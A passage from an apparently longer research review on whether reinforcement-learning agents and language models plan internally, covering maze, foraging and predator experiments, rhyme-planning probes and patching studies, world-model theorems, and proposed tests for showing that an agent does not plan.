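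The shortcut view predicts something like this, because an agent that seldom meets an open gap can still earn its reward by the long route every time, only a little later, so training puts little pressure on it to improve. But such an agent also gets less practice with the gap. Liu and Borisyuk think all the agents might learn to use it consistently with longer training.

The researchers also found that the network's activity differed according to which route the agent was about to take, even when the agent was in similar positions. The difference grew as agents learned to use the gap, and this held even when the researchers looked only at episodes with the gap open. The network therefore seems to represent the route the agent will take.

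That isn't evidence that the agent compared the routes, since it could have learned to take the long way if it sees pink and the gap if it doesn't. Agents that often found the gap open saw the pink wall less often, yet they responded to it more strongly by the end of training. This suggests that the network learned about the wall more from using it as a cue to earn reward than from seeing it often.

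With only two layouts, an agent can learn a response to each. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, studied a task with far more possible changes. Every day, an agent has to find its way from home to food through a grid of barriers, seeing only the four neighbouring squares. About 10% of the barriers change overnight, and 2% of the agent's moves go wrong.

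The researchers wrote the strategies by hand, so their experiment shows when planning is useful, but not whether training would produce it. The planning agent remembers barriers and food from previous days, estimates how reliable each memory is, and searches for a route on the resulting map. If the plan fails, it plans again or explores the squares it has visited least that day. The greedy agents don't have a map, but they can sense, as if by smell, which moves bring them closer to the food.

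These are the numbers of steps to food on a 15 × 15 grid, over 20 days in each of 50 environments:

| Strategy | Mean steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1,965 | 1,200 |
| Repeats yesterday's path, explores if it fails | 209 | 155 |
| Greedy, wanders at random when stuck | 200 | 37 |
| Greedy, tries the least-visited squares when stuck | 99 | 33 |
| Plans on a remembered map, explores if it fails | 80 | 35 |
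| Plans with complete knowledge | 15.5 | 14 |

The two greedy agents and the planning agent take almost the same median number of steps, so planning makes little difference on a typical day. The greedy agent that wanders at random has a much higher mean because it gets stuck for hundreds of steps on some days. Remembering which squares it has visited that day removes most of this disadvantage.

The planning agent loses much of its time at the beginning, when it doesn't yet know where the food is. Excluding the first day or so, its mean falls to 50 steps. Its performance also depends on how much it remembers. When the food alternated between two corners and no moves went wrong, an agent that remembered only the previous day needed 178 steps on average, while one that remembered two days needed 28.

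Planning helped more on larger grids, as long as the agent's moves were accurate. On the largest grids, the greedy agent that wanders at random needed over 30 times as many steps as the planning agent. Some of this gap probably comes from memory, since that greedy agent doesn't remember where it has been.

As more moves went wrong, the benefit of planning shrank, and eventually the greedy agent did better. The planning agent works out its position by counting its moves, so each error makes its map less accurate. Larger grids can make this worse because errors have longer to accumulate. A larger grid can therefore help or hurt planning, depending on how reliable the agent's map is.

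### Obstacles, predators and time

A pursuer creates a different problem because a route that was safe at the start may become dangerous. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) simulated prey that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased it. The simulations varied the number of obstacles, which blocked both movement and sight.

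The planning prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator behaves. Before each move, it built a tree of up to 5,000 possible future states, which let it look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. The habitual prey chose one of the routes that had previously saved planning prey and followed it to the end, wherever the predator went.

Prey that planned survived significantly more often than prey that relied on habit only at middling levels of clutter, from 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is open ground. On open ground, nearly all the successful routes followed the edges, so habit worked just as well as planning. In dense clutter, the successful routes were also similar to one another. At middling levels, the prey could hide behind obstacles and choose among several routes, and the best choice depended on the predator's position.

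Mugan and MacIver also found that, in the environments with the most varied routes, planning prey that could see five squares or fewer did no better than habitual prey with long sight. They then built prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas and otherwise acted from habit. Its survival rate was not significantly different from that of prey that planned all the time, so even in an environment where planning helps, it may help only in certain places.

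However, the habitual prey is a weak comparison because it ignores the predator once it has chosen a route. A trained reactive policy could respond to the predator's current position at every step without predicting where it will go. The experiment therefore shows where fixed routines fail, but it doesn't show that agents need to plan there.

Madani and colleagues found a similar pattern without a predator. When the barriers never changed and every move was accurate, the agent that repeated yesterday's path compared with the planning agent as follows on a 15 × 15 grid:

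| Share of squares with barriers | Repeats yesterday's path | Plans on a remembered map |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 steps | 14 steps |
| 10% | 44.6 steps | 14.5 steps |
| 20% | 35.2 steps | 15.8 steps |
| 30% | 28.7 steps | 16.4 steps |

The benefit of planning was largest with few barriers and declined as more were added. One likely reason is that dense barriers leave fewer routes to choose from, so the first path the agent finds is less likely to be a long detour. More obstacles did not steadily increase the benefit of planning in either experiment.

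Time pressure can further reduce the benefit of planning. Mugan and MacIver point out that the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, while a habit always takes the same time. The pacing that Taufeeque and colleagues found in Sokoban works only because the board stays still while the agent paces. In a chase, walking in a loop could let the predator catch up.

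### When agents manage without a planner

Researchers have also made mazes harder, or given agents a planning procedure, and found that other strategies performed equally well. The most direct comparison is in a student's laboratory report from the University of Tübingen, *Stress-testing rollout-based planning and benchmarking continuous-time foraging* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari rebuilt the agent of Jensen and colleagues, which can spend time simulating a route before it moves, and then trained a similar agent without this ability.

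The agents trained on 4 × 4 mazes. Each maze started with only one route between any two squares, and Ansari then added a fixed number of openings. More openings make a maze easier because they create shorter routes. With three added openings, the planning agent and an agent with only a recurrent memory and learned responses both reached the goal about seven times in 50 seconds. The planning agent spent about 32% of its actions on planning but collected no more reward than the other agent.

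Jensen and colleagues had found that their trained agent did worse when they prevented it from planning. The two results are compatible because an agent that has learned to depend on its plans can do worse without them, while an agent that never had them can learn another way to act.

Ansari also tested agents on mazes unlike those they had trained on:

| Extra openings in training | Where the planning agent did better | Where it did worse or had no advantage |
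|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3 openings | 5 to 12 openings |
| 6 | About 2 to 9 openings | The most closed and most open mazes |
| 10 | Most clearly at 8 openings | 0 to 2 openings |

Planning helped in the hardest mazes if the agent had trained on them. But agents trained on open mazes lost that advantage in harder ones. Planning was useful where the agent's learned model was still accurate. When Ansari moved an agent from mazes with no extra openings to mazes with 12, the model's accuracy at predicting the next square fell from nearly 100% to about 70%. In about 90% of the errors, the model predicted that the agent would stay put when it could move.

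This weakens the argument that search copes better with unfamiliar environments. Search can adapt a decision to a new situation only if the agent correctly predicts what its moves will do there. The student report covers very small mazes and five training runs per condition, so it can't establish how often this happens in larger tasks. But its results fit those of Hamrick and colleagues, who found that errors in MuZero's learned model limited the benefit of extra search.

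Adding obstacles can also make learning fail altogether. Madani and colleagues trained DQN on their foraging task. On an empty 15 × 15 grid, it eventually learned a good path, averaging 80 steps to the food over 20 days and 20 over 200 days. With barriers on 10% of the squares, learning became unstable. In some environments, the agent still needed tens of thousands of steps after several days.

DQN has to find the food by chance and then pass information about the reward back from square to square, and barriers make both tasks harder. The agent's cached values became unreliable, and it did not learn to plan. But it learned in a single environment over a limited number of days, so the experiment tests how quickly an agent can adapt and doesn't show what it would learn from long training on many layouts.

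### Where the explanations make different predictions

If agents don't plan because their tasks don't require it, they should begin to plan when simpler strategies stop working. Results on the path-star graph count against this prediction, because language models given standard training learned a shortcut that often failed. A task can require a method that a network doesn't learn. However, those models learned from correct answers rather than reward, so the result may not apply to reinforcement-learning agents.

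The shortcut view predicts more specifically that harder tasks should help when they come with easier versions that reward part of a plan. The path-finding experiments of Xu and colleagues support this, since their models learned from five-step problems what they could not learn from longer ones. Making every training problem harder can therefore prevent a network from learning a method it is able to use.

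If planning disappears because it takes time, varied layouts should preserve it, and the contrast between Labiosa and Hanna's agent and Jensen and colleagues' agent suggests that they do. But Ansari found that an agent without a planning action did equally well on new mazes of the kind it had trained on, which complicates the comparison. Variety can keep an agent planning even when planning isn't the only good strategy. An agent that has learned to use its plans may earn less reward at first if it drops them, even though an agent trained differently manages without them.

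Guez and colleagues trained two networks, DRC and an LSTM, on the same kind of Sokoban levels, but only DRC did better with extra thinking time. A task that rewards planning is therefore not enough to produce an agent that benefits from time to think, because the design of the network also matters. The LSTM may not have learned to plan, or it may have learned a kind of planning that extra time doesn't improve.

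## Whether tests can show that an agent is not planning

A negative result on a test for planning is informative only if the test would probably have detected planning in an agent that plans. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test detects 60% of agents that plan and wrongly flags 10% of agents that don't. If half of all agents plan, an agent with a negative result still has a 31% chance of being a planner. Three negative results would lower this to 8%, but only if the tests' errors are independent, and three probes that look for the wrong thing in the same layer would provide little more evidence than one.

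Nobody knows these rates for the real tests, because there are too few networks known to plan or known not to plan. But researchers do know several ways each test can go wrong.

### Errors in both directions

| Test | How it can miss planning | How it can report planning that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Success on new levels | The agent plans with an inaccurate model and fails | A simple rule, such as following walls, also works on the new levels |
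| Thinking steps | The agent already has time to finish its plan | The extra time helps with something else, such as taking in the whole board |
| Blocked routes and moved goals | The agent doesn't recognise the change, or pursues a different goal | The agent has learned a direct response to a wall in that position |
| Probes | The plan has a form or location that the probe can't read | The future move is easy to predict from the present situation |
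| Interventions | The agent has another copy of the plan elsewhere | The edit triggers the move directly or changes a cue the agent reacts to |

Thinking steps would miss the ResNet trained on Sokoban, for example, although a probe could read its future box moves.

### A future move that is readable but unused

A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains enough information to predict a later move, but the network may not have computed that move yet. Suppose an agent sees a red key at the start of a level and will have to choose between a red door and a blue door 20 moves later. If the agent remembers the colour, a probe can predict which door it will take. But the agent may only be storing the colour, and may not choose a door until it reaches them.

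Rhyming couplets raise the same problem in language models. After a first line that ends in "fright", a model might end the second line with "night". It could choose "night" in advance and write towards it, or it could choose the word only when it reaches the end of the line, by looking back at "fright". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses in advance. They found candidate rhyme words in its activity at the line break, before it had written any of the second line.

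In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 open models from three families. They trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activity at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line. In ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

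To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui ran pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activity at one position from one run into the other, in all layers at once, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other word:

| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the line break |
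|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the line break made much difference. In the other 13, the rate at the line break never exceeded 7%. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may pick up the rhyme only because the network attends to the previous word, without any later computation using that information.

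The researchers traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information between positions in the text. But they caution that the line break might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts new activity there. Their rates also come from just five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each.

The near-zero rates show that the other models don't rely on a plan stored at the line break. They could still form a plan at the last word of the first line, or partway through the second.

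Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What's the plan?* that this kind of planning is universal in language models, from 1 billion parameters upwards. They tested 23 models by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activity at one position. The pattern was the average difference in activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another.

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The two studies therefore largely agree about where interventions work and differ mainly in what they conclude from it. An effect at the last word is weak evidence of planning, because steering there would also change the rhyme in a model that just looks back at that word when it produces the rhyme.

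Maar and colleagues have better evidence from a second test. They took the models' second lines, removed the first line and the final word, and asked for a new final word. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the line already favoured that rhyme. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the old one.

This shows that the rhyme influences the middle of the line, but the model may not have chosen an ending. It may instead have learned that certain phrases are common after certain sounds.

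*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar test on the same family of models, Qwen3, but reaches a different conclusion. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models. But when the researchers kept the words written under steering and then turned steering off, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the sample included only couplets that the models had rhymed successfully. The researchers conclude that these models represent a rhyme in advance but don't prepare the line for it.

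### A negative result with a stated limit

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four small open models and could not. The study is useful because Jacopin reports how large an effect it could have missed.

Jacopin's most direct test used two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied all of Gemma 2 2B's activity at the line break after that word from one poem into the other, then let the model write the fourth line. The source poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without copying. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The activity at the line break differed between the poems, so it contained information about the third line's last word, but that information had almost no effect on the rhyme.

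Jacopin also checked the method. Copying a poem's own activity back into it changed nothing, as expected. In a separate steering experiment, the procedure strongly affected the trained model but had no comparable effect on a copy with random weights.

Another steering experiment shows how easily a measure of success can mislead. Jacopin steered the model towards the word "around" at the line break, and the number of lines with a matching rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. This increase alone doesn't show that the plan changed, because the steering had also made "around" the first word of 703 lines, and some of them repeated it at the end. When Jacopin excluded lines in which "around" appeared before the final word, the count was 20 without steering and 4 with it.

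Jacopin describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" rather than "refuted". All four models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the copying test covers only one of them. Llama 3.2 1B was unsuitable because it rhymed in at most 8% of lines in poems of this form, so a changed rhyme would have been too rare to notice. A task can show whether an agent plans only if the agent is reasonably good at it.

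### Removing the reason for a move

A behavioural test can also check whether an agent makes one move for the sake of a later one. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) illustrates this with a maze that has a long, winding route to the goal. A short detour leads to a key, which opens a door to a shortcut. Fetching the key is worthwhile only if the agent can later go through the door.

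Their strategic link score is the drop in the probability of the earlier decision when the later one becomes unavailable:

$$\text{score} = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi^{\text{blocked}}(a \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is the earlier action, taken in state $s$, and $\pi^{\text{blocked}}$ is the policy planned with the later action forbidden. The score is 1 if an agent always fetches the key when it can use the door and never fetches it when it can't. In the example maze, forbidding an unrelated move did not stop the agent from fetching the key.

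Two agents can behave identically and still have different scores. Suppose an agent makes two moves, and its choice depends only on which room it is in. In room 1, action A keeps it there and action B takes it to room 2. The rewards follow one of two schemes:

| Scheme | A in room 1 | B in room 1 | A in room 2 | B in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

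The best policy under either scheme is to take B twice, for a total of 3. If B is then forbidden in room 2, starting with B earns only 1.5 under the first scheme, while taking A twice earns 2. The agent switches to A, so the score is 1. Under the second scheme, starting with B still earns 2.5, more than the 2 from taking A twice, so the agent doesn't switch and the score is 0. Watching the agents in the original environment would never reveal this difference.

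Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's score doesn't show whether a trained network plans when it acts, because they compute it by running the planning algorithm again with the action forbidden. An agent that looks up stored values would also score 1 if it were allowed to retrain with the door blocked, since it would learn to leave the key alone.

To test a trained network, researchers would have to block the door where the agent can see it, leave the weights unchanged, and check whether the agent skips the key on its first attempt. Even then, skipping the key could be a learned response to blocked doors rather than planning.

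The score can also miss planning. If a key opens two doors to equally good shortcuts, blocking one of them gives the agent no reason to leave the key behind. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that their definition doesn't capture such links.

Their traffic simulation shows that a distant event can affect an agent's decision without the agent foreseeing it. Drivers could leave a main road for a highway at any of ten junctions, and the researchers closed the main road beyond the last one. Most of the drivers who changed their route did so at the ninth junction, although the best collective response would have been to leave at the first. At the first junction, however, more drivers than before chose the main road, because the closure had relieved congestion that previously led some to avoid it. No driver had to look nine junctions ahead for the closure to affect this choice.

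### A world model without planning

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a model of its environment. Planning requires some way to predict what actions lead to, but tests can't rule out planning in these agents by showing that they lack such a model.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and a possible route from every state to every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, then someone who sees only the agent's choices can calculate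 an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When $P = 0.7$, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ reveals $P$ to within 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals it about as precisely when $n = 1{,}001$. Even poor performance on very long goals therefore requires accurate information about the environment.

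The proof extracts this information from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent will try it ten times. By its first action, the agent must commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than 6 times, so a good agent chooses that goal. When $r$ is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most 7 times, so the agent switches. The switch shows that the typical number of successes is 7 out of 10. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

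The result is different for myopic agents, which only have to bring about an outcome immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect myopic agent's choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. Such an agent may still have a model, but it doesn't need one to make its choices.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents can't fully see. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

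None of this shows that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. An outsider could work out the environment's probabilities from the table, but an agent using it would only look up its next action.

The theorem also does little to show that an agent is not planning. An agent whose choices imply a poor model can't perform well across all these goals, but it might still be planning, only badly. And the theorem doesn't apply to the many agents that pursue only one kind of goal, including those trained on Sokoban.

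### AI systems looking for a known planner

The best way to find out how often an investigation misses planning is to run it on a network that plans. Du and Chung did something close to this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), although their aim was to test AI systems as researchers. They gave the systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The systems had no internet access and did not receive the findings of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts.

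Du and Chung's own system, Station, lets six AI agents choose research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. The other systems had the same total time for experiments:

| System | Share of the known findings recovered |
|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% |
| Station without two features that encourage persistence | 57.9% |
| AI Scientist-v2, with three different language models | 6.1% to 19.2% |
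| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% |

Station was better at finding future moves with probes than at changing the plan or explaining how the network forms it. It did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The other systems recovered almost nothing beyond probe results. The records Du and Chung examined suggest that these systems chose unsuitable probe targets early on, which held back all their later work.

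One investigator thus found rich evidence of planning in the same network where another found very little. If one of the weaker systems had reported "no evidence of planning", that result would have been due more to its choice of probes than to the network.

The scores seem reliable, since an author of the original study agreed with the automatic marking on 64 of 66 judgments. The language models' training data may have included the original study, but models from the same companies did badly in the other systems, so memorization alone can't explain Station's result. The scores count specific findings, so they don't directly measure how often a system would wrongly conclude that an agent doesn't plan.

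### Tests that would support a claim of no planning

No single test is enough, but a combination could make the claim credible if the tests have different weaknesses:

1. **Levels that require foresight.** The agent should be competent at the task in general, and the test levels should defeat the simple rules it might be using. Otherwise neither success nor failure says much.
2. **Pairs of levels that differ only far away.** A distant wall, for example, should change the best first move. The same wall placed nearby should change the agent's move, which confirms that the agent recognises walls. If the distant wall never does so in 300 varied pairs, the agent probably responds to such walls less than 1% of the time.
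3. **Extra time, and a look at each layer.** Thinking steps can reveal planning in a network with memory. In a network without memory, researchers have to check whether a plan forms from one layer to the next.
4. **Probes with several targets.** They should look for future moves, future positions and the values of alternative routes, throughout the network. Each needs a comparison with a probe that sees only the input.
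5. **Interventions that don't depend on a probe.** Researchers can copy all the activity at a given point from one level of a matched pair into the other. They should also change several locations at once, in case the network keeps more than one copy of its plan.
6. **The same tests on known cases.** They should detect planning in a network such as DRC, and find none in a network with random weights or an agent that looks up stored values.
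7. **A working alternative.** Researchers should be able to state the rule that the agent follows instead and use it to predict the agent's moves, including its mistakes, on levels where a planner would act differently.

Even then, researchers should state the limits of their claim. They could reasonably conclude that on mazes of a certain kind, an agent hardly ever takes account of anything more than five moves away, but "this agent does not plan" is too broad.
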